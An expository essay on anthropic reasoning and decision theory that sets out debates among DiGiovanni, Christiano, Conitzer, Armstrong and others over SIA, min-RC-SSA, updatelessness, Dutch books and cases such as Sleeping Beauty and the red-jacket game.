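In the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, raised a problem about agents that can change themselves. Such an agent may expect its future self to do things it now disapproves of, because the future self will have updated or will care specially about itself. The agent doesn't want to fix those actions in advance, since its future self will be able to think better than it can now. Instead, it has reason to make itself updateless and drop the special concern for itself. If most agents that can do this do so, most agents in the universe will descend from them, and almost none will update anthropically. Dai found it odd that a correct way of forming beliefs should be so rare.

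DiGiovanni doesn't find it odd. Those agents refrain from updating because their predecessors bound them not to, and nobody has bound him. He agrees that you should make yourself updateless if you can, but with respect to the prior you have at the time, which already reflects everything you have updated on.

Whether Beauty accepts the waking bet depends on when she makes the change. If she makes it on Sunday, she freezes her credence in heads at 1/2 and refuses the bet. If she first gets the chance when she wakes, she freezes it at 1/3, still counts both tails wakings, and accepts.

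Dai then asked why the date of the change should matter so much. You might resolve today that, if you ever conclude that updatelessness is correct, you will adopt it with respect to today's prior. If you later reach that conclusion, you could reason that you would have made the same resolution at 15 had you known about the idea, and act as if you had made it then. Dai also pointed out that people are moved by philosophical ideas rather than by a decision theory with a precise algorithm and utility function, so no formula settles which prior they should go back to.

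DiGiovanni agreed about people but saw no mistake to correct. A hypothetical predecessor, choosing before knowing who he would be, might have wanted him to act differently, but DiGiovanni doesn't share that perspective. He also doubted that delaying the change would always work. If you hope to cooperate with agents who are in your situation today, your decisions may no longer be correlated with theirs by the time you change.

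### The buy-and-copy lottery

In January 2026 a commenter on Christiano's post described a case in which the commitment that looks best to the agent is a bad one. You have \$10 and care only about how much money a certain charity receives. You can donate the \$10 now, or buy a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning \$100. You can also cheaply create up to 1,000 copies of yourself in any epistemic state you like. The plan is to buy the ticket and, if it wins, create 1,000 copies with the same evidence you have now.

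If you follow this plan, 1,001 people have your evidence in the world where the ticket wins and one person has it where the ticket loses. So SIA gives

$$P(\text{win}\mid\text{buy and copy}) = \frac{0.01\cdot 1001}{0.01\cdot 1001 + 0.99\cdot 1} = \frac{10.01}{11} = 0.91.$$

Under EDT, the plan is worth \$91 to you and donating is worth \$10. Yet if a hundred people in separate worlds followed the plan, about one would win, and the charities would receive \$100 in total instead of the \$1,000 they would get if everyone donated. The 91% is calculated correctly, because 1,001 of the 1,100 people with your evidence across those worlds are in the one where the ticket won.

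Christiano's diagnosis of double-counting doesn't fit this case, because the charity gets the \$100 once, however many copies there are, and you count the copies only in your credence. The problem arises because your choice is evidence about how many copies there are. Under min-RC-SSA, the chance of winning stays at 1% and the plan is worth \$1. A CDT agent who follows SIA would also refuse, because a copy's choice makes no difference to the charity and the original's purchase still has only a 1% chance of winning.

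Commitment helped Beauty because on Sunday she knew that she wasn't yet in the experiment. Here you may already be a copy when you consider committing, and your own valuation favours committing to buy-and-copy. If you had considered the plan yesterday, when you had evidence that the copies would all lack, you would have valued it at \$1 and committed to donating instead. But you can make copies in any state, so yesterday you could have planned to copy yesterday's state, and you would have valued that plan at \$91. Committing earlier helps only if there is some earlier moment whose state you couldn't later copy.

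DiGiovanni had already set aside this kind of case, known as "managing the anthropic news", in a footnote to his 2024 essay. He finds the behaviour quite counterintuitive but no different in kind from what EDT recommends elsewhere. He compares it to XOR Blackmail, among other cases, in which a perfect predictor sends you a letter asking for money only if either a disaster has happened or you will pay, but not both. Once you have the letter, refusing means that the disaster has happened, so EDT recommends paying. DiGiovanni accepts this and notes that an EDT agent could have committed beforehand not to pay. He adds that it shouldn't matter whether a principle's strange implications are realistic.

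The comparison with XOR Blackmail holds for the reasoning after the letter arrives. But before it arrives, you can see that a commitment to refuse is worth making, and the lottery may offer no such opportunity. DiGiovanni can still accept the result, as he does in XOR Blackmail, but he can't make it less troubling by saying that an agent who foresaw the problem would have committed in advance.

### Updating on proofs

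Another comment on Christiano's post, revised in April and May 2026, suggests that if an EDT agent shouldn't update on observations, the same might hold for mathematics. Take two independent mathematical statements, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, each with probability 1/2, and let $X$ be the claim that both are true. Half of your many copies try to prove $Y_1$ and half try $Y_2$. Each copy whose statement is true proves it, and no copy has time to try the other statement.

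You prove $Y_1$, so your credence in $X$ rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Now someone offers you a bet that wins \$1 if $X$ is true and loses \$2 if it is false. If $X$ is true, all your copies have found a proof and bet with you, and if it is false only half have. Counting in pairs, with one copy working on each statement, you value the bet at

$$\tfrac12\cdot 2\cdot 1 - \tfrac12\cdot 1\cdot 2 = 0,$$

and a tiny sweetener would make you accept. Before anyone tried to prove anything, the same policy was worth $\tfrac14\cdot 2\cdot 1 - \tfrac12\cdot 1\cdot 2 = -\$0.50$ per pair.

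A bookmaker can exploit this with one bet before the attempt and another after a successful proof.

| | Your statement is false | $X$ is true | Only your statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 0 | −\$1.00 | +\$1.10 |
| After the proof | no bet | +\$0.70 | −\$1.20 |
| Total | 0 | −\$0.30 | −\$0.10 |

You accept the second bet because you value it at $\tfrac12\cdot 2\cdot 0.70 - \tfrac12\cdot 1.20 = \$0.10$ per pair. Together, the two bets do not quite guarantee a loss, since you break even if your statement is false, but you can never come out ahead.

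Another commenter noted that the bets are almost identical to those Conitzer used against two Beauties with a joint account. Proving $Y_1$ corresponds to waking in the white room, and proving $Y_2$ to waking in the black one. The main difference is that in Conitzer's story somebody always wakes, whereas here both statements may be false.

The comparison also suggests that mathematics isn't essential. One reply pointed out that the calculation would be the same if the two statements were independent claims about cosmology and the proofs were decisive experiments. The odds you want depend on which copies you think you are correlated with. If your choice is evidence only about copies who proved the same statement as you, the same number of them bet whether $X$ is true or false, so you want even odds, which are also the right odds ex ante.

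The commenter who proposed the bets thinks the case against updating on proofs is weaker than the case against updating on observations. This is because the commenter can see no logical counterpart to the buy-and-copy lottery, and because having proved one half of a conjunction is less common than having unreliable evidence about a mathematical fact.

Such updates would also be hard to give up. Someone who refuses to update on the proof of $Y_1$ must keep her credence in $X$ at 1/4 while looking at a proof of half of $X$. Another commenter asked whether she could still learn mathematics or think of new hypotheses, or would have to freeze those credences too. Commitment would work for these bets, because she can foresee both possible results before she tries the proof. It won't work for logical knowledge in general because, as DiGiovanni points out, there was never an earlier time when she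 was waiting to find out whether she would exist.

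## Whether beliefs should answer to betting results

An agent who can't commit her way out of every bad bet might still have the right credences. To conclude otherwise, you have to assume that a rule for forming beliefs is only as good as the bets it leads to. DiGiovanni calls this view pragmatism about anthropics, and in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* he splits it into two premises:

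- Beliefs Should Pay Rent: you should endorse an update rule if and only if you use it, meaning that you choose whatever has the highest expected utility by its probabilities, and the resulting decisions meet appealing standards, such as not exposing you to a Dutch book.
- No Independent Justification for Updating: if a rule fails either test in some situations, you have no positive reason to prefer it to another rule in other situations.

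Without the second premise, someone could grant that SIA leads to bad bets in Sleeping Beauty and still use it to estimate how many people will ever live.

Christiano reaches a similar position from the calculator case. On his view, updating describes something that happens inside an expected-utility calculation, and isn't a step you take beforehand to get the inputs. Suppose the calculator shows "true", and a bet wins $a$ if X is true and loses $b$ if it is false. An EDT agent who cares about all $N$ copies and keeps her prior of 1/2 accepts when

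$$\tfrac12\cdot 0.99N\cdot a - \tfrac12\cdot 0.01N\cdot b > 0,$$

or in other words when $99a > b$. She bets like someone who is 99% confident in X, although she never changed the 1/2. The 0.99 comes in as the share of her copies who would be betting. If "belief" means the odds at which you bet, Christiano can still say that he believes X with 99% confidence, but this belief is an output of the calculation.

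Christiano does let some epistemic principles, such as simplicity, constrain the inputs. DiGiovanni sees no principled reason to use epistemic virtues to choose between priors but ignore them when choosing between update rules. Christiano could answer that the calculation requires a prior but not an update. This assumes that beliefs exist only to feed the calculation, which DiGiovanni denies. He asks whether someone who faced a single decision in their whole life, with no bookmaker and no long run of bets, would have no reason to believe one thing rather than another. Dutch book arguments also depend on a basic principle of their own, either dynamic consistency or normative updatelessness.

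There are also games in which a plainly wrong credence earns more than the right one. Conitzer adds a biased coin to the game in which Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right. The coin lands heads with 99% probability, and the payoffs are then as before. On tails, she gets \$100 each time she presses Left. She wakes three times either way, so her credence in heads should stay at 99%. A CDT agent with that credence presses Right every time and averages \$99. If she were mistakenly 99% sure of tails, she would press Left every time and average \$201. Conitzer thinks this would be luck and would not make her credence any more correct. A pragmatist can blame CDT, since an EDT agent with the right credence also presses Left. But if the decision theory can be to blame for a bad result here, it can also be to blame when an EDT agent who follows SIA does badly.

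### Ten people and some red jackets

Pragmatists who recommend EDT with min-RC-SSA also have to show that it leads to good bets. As DiGiovanni understands the proof that this combination is ex ante optimal, it requires two conditions:

- The agents in exactly your epistemic situation are the same agents who act as you do.
- You care about their payoffs as much as your own.

Both hold by construction in the model Tewolde and colleagues use, where the player has a single utility function and her choices are correlated only at points she can't tell apart.

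Conitzer's Dutch book with coloured rooms breaks the first condition, because Beauty's choices match even though her evidence differs. Conitzer also gives a simpler example with a three-sided coin. If it lands heads, Beauty wakes once in room 1. If it lands tails, she wakes once in room 2, and if it lands on edge, she wakes once in each room. Pressing Left pays 3 on heads or tails and nothing on edge. Pressing Right pays 2 per waking on edge and nothing otherwise. Before the toss, always pressing Left has an expected value of 2, and always pressing Right has an expected value of 4/3. But when a follower of min-RC-SSA wakes in room 1, she rules out tails and gives heads and edge 1/2 each. If she takes her choice as evidence of what she does in room 2, she calculates an expected value of 3/2 for Left and 2 for Right. So she presses Right, and for the same reason she presses Right in room 2.

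DiGiovanni adapts an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to get a case of the opposite kind, in which people share your evidence but may not act as you do. You close your eyes and enter a room with nine other people. God picks one of the ten at random and tosses a fair coin. On heads only that person gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Each wearer can accept a deal that wins \$(1 + $C$) on heads and loses \$1 on tails. The wearers can't see each other, they have the same evidence, and they know they all go through the same reasoning. You find you are wearing a jacket.

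Before the toss, the policy of accepting is worth $\tfrac12(1+C) - \tfrac12\cdot 10$ to the group, so it is good only if $C$ is above 9. Under min-RC-SSA, your credence in heads stays at 1/2, because somebody gets a jacket either way. SIA and max-RC-SSA both lower it to 1/11, because all ten people get jackets on tails and only one does on heads.

Let $d$ be the amount by which your accepting raises each other wearer's probability of accepting. If you care about everyone equally, you count $1+9d$ losers on tails. You accept when $C > 9d$ if you haven't updated, and when $C > 9+90d$ if you have. If you care only about your own money, $d$ doesn't matter. The table gives the value $C$ must exceed.

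| Wearer | EDT without updating (heads 1/2) | EDT with updating (heads 1/11) | Judged before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial, fully correlated ($d = 1$) | 9 | 99 | 9 |
| Impartial, half correlated ($d = 1/2$) | 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Impartial, uncorrelated ($d = 0$) | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Selfish | 0 | 9 | 9 |

So not updating works perfectly for an impartial agent whose choice goes with everyone else's, as updating does for a selfish one. Between these extremes, both go wrong. Under the prior, a dollar lost on tails counts ten times as much as a dollar gained on heads. An impartial agent who hasn't updated gives the lost dollar a relative weight of $1+9d$, and one who has updated gives it $10(1+9d)$. The updated agent's weight is closer to ten, measured as a ratio, when $d$ is below about 0.24.

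DiGiovanni suggests that unconscious factors could make people with the same evidence decide differently, though he knows of no peer-reviewed example. These factors may not help him. If all ten people reason identically and random disturbances then change what some of them do, you could treat the conclusion of your reasoning as your choice. The disturbances are as likely to affect you as anyone else, so you would again count all ten equally and want $C$ above 9. The case also requires that people have no evidence distinguishing them from each other. If you remember your own name, then even under min-RC-SSA you can rule out the worlds where someone else got the only jacket, and your credence in heads falls to 1/11.

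A pragmatist can also reply that these failures favour full updatelessness and do nothing for updating. An updateless agent keeps counting the worlds in which someone else has the only jacket. If she is impartial, she accepts when

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1+9d}{10}\,(1+C) - \tfrac12\,(1+9d) > 0.$$

The factor $1+9d$ cancels, so she wants $C$ above 9 whatever the correlation, and a selfish updateless agent wants the same. One commenter on DiGiovanni's essay put the complaint more bluntly, saying that when a theory has a flaw you should fix it, not use it to justify adding more.

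DiGiovanni uses both this case and Conitzer's coloured rooms only to deny that ex ante results favour min-RC-SSA for people who keep updateful EDT, and Christiano doesn't keep it. But an updateless agent doesn't use any update rule in the sense of the first premise, so her good bets don't support min-RC-SSA.

### What you value and what you believe

If Beauty chose her credence for its betting results, it would depend on her decision theory and her values. Briggs's result implies that she should then be a halfer under EDT and a thirder under CDT. If she favoured EDT and then read a persuasive defence of CDT, she would have to become more confident that the coin had landed tails, although she had learned nothing about the coin. In the red-jacket case, the credence with the best betting results also depends on whether she is altruistic. DiGiovanni calls this way of forming beliefs "bizarrely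 ad hoc" and can't think of another domain where beliefs should depend on uncertainty about values in this way.

Some of this dependence might be reasonable. If you are unsure which update rule is correct, and think a correct rule can't lead a rational agent into a sure loss, becoming more confident in EDT gives you some reason to doubt SIA. It is much harder to see why caring less about other people should change your beliefs about a coin toss.

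Researchers have also tried fitting beliefs to decisions to help CDT. In Newcomb's problem, unlike Transparent Newcomb, you can't see into the large box, and the small one holds \$1,000. CDT normally recommends taking both. But if you give credence 1/2 to being a simulation that the predictor is running to make her prediction, leaving the \$1,000 is worth \$499,500 more than taking it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study how far this approach extends, including to predictors who don't literally simulate anyone, in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* In one of their examples, a prisoner whose twin faces a similar choice twice gives 1/7 to being herself and 6/7 to being one of her twin's simulations of her. CDT is then compatible with the ex ante optimal policy, but it would be strange to arrive at those numbers by asking who you are. Cooper et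 al. also find cases in which no reasonable theory of such beliefs makes CDT compatible with the best policy.

DiGiovanni quotes Carlsmith's surprise that people writing on anthropics adjust, or perhaps contort, their epistemology to bet a certain way "instead of just, you know, betting that way". Carlsmith's remark is a good reason to keep beliefs and bets apart, but it doesn't settle which bets to make. A thirder could follow his advice by keeping her credence at 1/3 and refusing Briggs's waking bet. DiGiovanni thinks she should accept the bet if she isn't bound by a commitment, but he isn't sure Carlsmith would agree.

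Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, takes the influence of values on bets as a reason to do without anthropic probabilities altogether. Armstrong's theory uses the probabilities that an outsider would give to each world, Beauty's values, and the fact that her copies decide alike. Suppose that at each waking she can buy a coupon for $x$ pounds that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she adds up her copies' winnings, the policy of buying is worth

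$$\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x) - \tfrac12 x = 1 - \tfrac32 x,$$

so she pays up to 2/3 of a pound. If she averages their winnings, it is worth $\tfrac12(1-x) - \tfrac12 x$, and she pays at most 1/2. A selfish Beauty pays up to 2/3 or 1/2 depending on whether she identifies with her body or her psychology.

If Beauty averages over $m$ other people as well, her highest price is

$$\frac{2(1+m)}{4+3m}.$$

This is the credence in tails that max-RC-SSA gives her when each world contains $m$ other observer-moments. Armstrong notes that choosing a reference class parallels choosing whom to care about.

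DiGiovanni and Armstrong can agree on all these prices. DiGiovanni thinks the prices mix beliefs with values, so you can't use them to work out what to believe. Armstrong thinks anthropic beliefs serve no further purpose once the prices are set. Long-run frequencies don't settle those beliefs, because you can count either wakings or experiments. Dutch books don't settle the choice between SIA and SSA either, which Armstrong considers one of the strongest signs that probability is the wrong tool.

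Armstrong's prices depend on what Beauty would commit herself to on Sunday. In some variants the experiment creates the agents, so they have no Sunday on which to commit. For these, Armstrong adds the principle that agents should decide alike in two problems with the same agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, however each problem came about. If a drug had made Beauty forget everything before Monday, she presumably wouldn't pay to recover those memories before deciding. DiGiovanni can accept this principle and still resist Armstrong's conclusion, because a Beauty who bound herself on Sunday no longer has the same choices as one who didn't.

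Conitzer considers a test that would remove the influence of values. Beauty gets chocolate immediately after each choice and cares about nothing earlier or later, so what she does on other days doesn't matter to her. Her bets should then match her beliefs. But Conitzer suspects that under such restrictive assumptions, we could learn little from the bets that we couldn't learn from the problem without them.

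### Who "I" might have been

DiGiovanni thinks that SIA and max-RC-SSA need a purely epistemic defence, and he derives both from one formula. He splits the likelihood of "I observe $x$" in a world $w$ into the probability that you exist in $w$ at all and the probability that, if you do, you are one of the observers who have the evidence $x$. If you are equally likely to be any of the $n(w)$ observers, and $k(w)$ of them have $x$, then

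$$P(\text{I observe } x \mid w) = P(\text{I exist} \mid w)\cdot\frac{k(w)}{n(w)}.$$

DiGiovanni admits that it is strange to ask how likely you were to exist, but sees two natural answers. One is that you were guaranteed to exist if the world had the right conditions. The first factor is then 1, and the formula gives max-RC-SSA. The other is that you were more likely to exist the more observers there were. The first factor is then proportional to $n(w)$, which cancels the denominator and leaves $k(w)$, the SIA likelihood. This second answer needs a limit on the number of observers, since a probability can't exceed 1. Armstrong points out that SIA breaks down when the expected number is infinite.

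The two factors matter in different cases. If nobody but Beauty exists, $k(w)/n(w)$ is 1 on both heads and tails, so a thirder must get the whole update from the probability of existing. In the red-jacket case there are ten people either way, so the probability of existing cancels and the update comes entirely from the assumption that you were equally likely to be any of them.

That assumption is the contested step. A follower of min-RC-SSA denies that chance was involved in which person you are. On this view, you are whoever you are, and if somebody has your evidence, that person is you. DiGiovanni instead takes "I" to refer to a first-person perspective, the one from which you have your own experiences and nobody else's. He thinks that, with no other information, this perspective is as likely to belong to one observer as to another. In the comments, he mentions that one of his epistemic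 principles is the principle of indifference, under which you divide your credence equally among possibilities you can't distinguish.

A critic in the comments objected that DiGiovanni calls the first view plausible but not obvious and then simply assumes the second. The critic is right that the second view is an assumption. The principle of indifference doesn't establish it, because the principle is a rule for dividing credence among possibilities, and a follower of min-RC-SSA doubts that you could have been someone else. But DiGiovanni claims only that the derivation is plausible.

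### Adding red paint twice

The same critic, apparently the pseudonymous Ape in the coat, whose series on anthropics includes *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (2023), compared SIA and EDT to two recipes for purple paint. One recipe adds red and then blue, and the other adds blue and then red. Good arguments for each recipe don't justify adding red twice. Beauty has to account for waking twice on tails. SIA does this in the probability of tails and EDT does it in the payoff, so using both counts the extra waking twice.

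DiGiovanni answered that he isn't aiming for ex ante optimality, if that is what the purple paint stands for. He also denied that SIA and EDT do the same job, since SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do. When he asked what made betting odds correct, the critic said that correct odds systematically lead to winning. DiGiovanni doesn't accept that standard, and he pointed out that no principled rule for belief guarantees that an EDT agent will count her copies exactly once.

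Counting the same number twice isn't always a mistake. Suppose either one or ten of the hundred people in a village have a disease, with equal probability. A doctor tests one villager at random and finds the disease. It is now ten times as likely that ten people have it as that only one does, and a treatment programme would help ten times as many people if ten have it. She should count both facts, and a policy chosen before the test would also count both.

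The difference is that her programme starts only if she happens to pick someone who is ill. In the red-jacket case, somebody gets the offer on heads even if you don't have the jacket. If you update, you discount the worlds where someone else gets the offer on heads, although your choice may be evidence about what that person does. By the ex ante standard, this makes the second count a mistake. The paint comparison explains well why the odds differ from the ex ante optimum, but it gives someone who rejects that standard no separate reason to change their beliefs.

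### Verdicts and reasons

In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (March 2026), DiGiovanni argues more generally that decision theorists make a mistake when they start from a verdict about a case and adjust their principles to fit. He compares them to an imagined friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game at a casino because playing seemed intuitively right. The friend couldn't work out the odds, but concludes that it must make sense to put higher probability on the outcomes where he wins. DiGiovanni argues that a verdict that you should choose an act is just a claim that you have decisive reasons for it, so the feeling that the verdict is correct can't be a further reason. He thinks such feelings can help you find reasons, but you then have to judge those reasons on their own merits.

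On this view, anyone who objects to Christiano's bet at 1,000 to 1 has to explain what is wrong with it, not just say that it looks terrible. They could say that the copies lose money on average by the prior, but whether to judge the bet by the prior is itself in dispute. By the same standard, DiGiovanni can't defend the assumption that you were equally likely to be any observer by saying that 1/3 is obviously the right answer for Beauty.

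A strong intuition might be evidence of good reasons that you can't yet put into words. DiGiovanni thinks this evidence is weak once you have thought hard about a case, because people get little feedback on whether their intuitions reflect such reasons. The calculator is a difficult example for him because anyone who repeatedly risked \$1,000 to win \$1 on a 99% reliable instrument would get plenty of feedback.

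DiGiovanni also thinks that justification runs from values and beliefs to preferences, and from preferences to choices. His example is an argument against incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. The argument criticizes a pattern of choices across several situations without explaining what is wrong with the preferences in any one of them. Most Dutch book arguments have this form, as do money pumps, in which someone pays for a series of trades and ends up worse off. DiGiovanni says his reasoning would arguably undermine most of these arguments, though he adds that there is much more to discuss.

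A defender of Briggs's argument can still offer dynamic consistency as a reason in its own right, and the essay allows reasons that vague. But the defender would then have to find the principle compelling without relying on the feeling that Beauty's bets are foolish.

The essay's argument also covers Dutch books whose bets are all offered at once, which time-slice rationality doesn't protect you from. Suppose you give heads and tails 60% each and pay 60 cents for a \$1 ticket on each. You spend \$1.20 and get \$1 back. This purchase may be open to objection even on DiGiovanni's terms, because refusing both tickets certainly leaves you better off than buying both, and he finds it intuitive without further support that you should prefer an act with certainly better consequences. Beauty has no such option when she wakes without having committed herself. She has already made the Sunday bet, and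 refusing the waking bet leaves her better off only if the coin landed heads.
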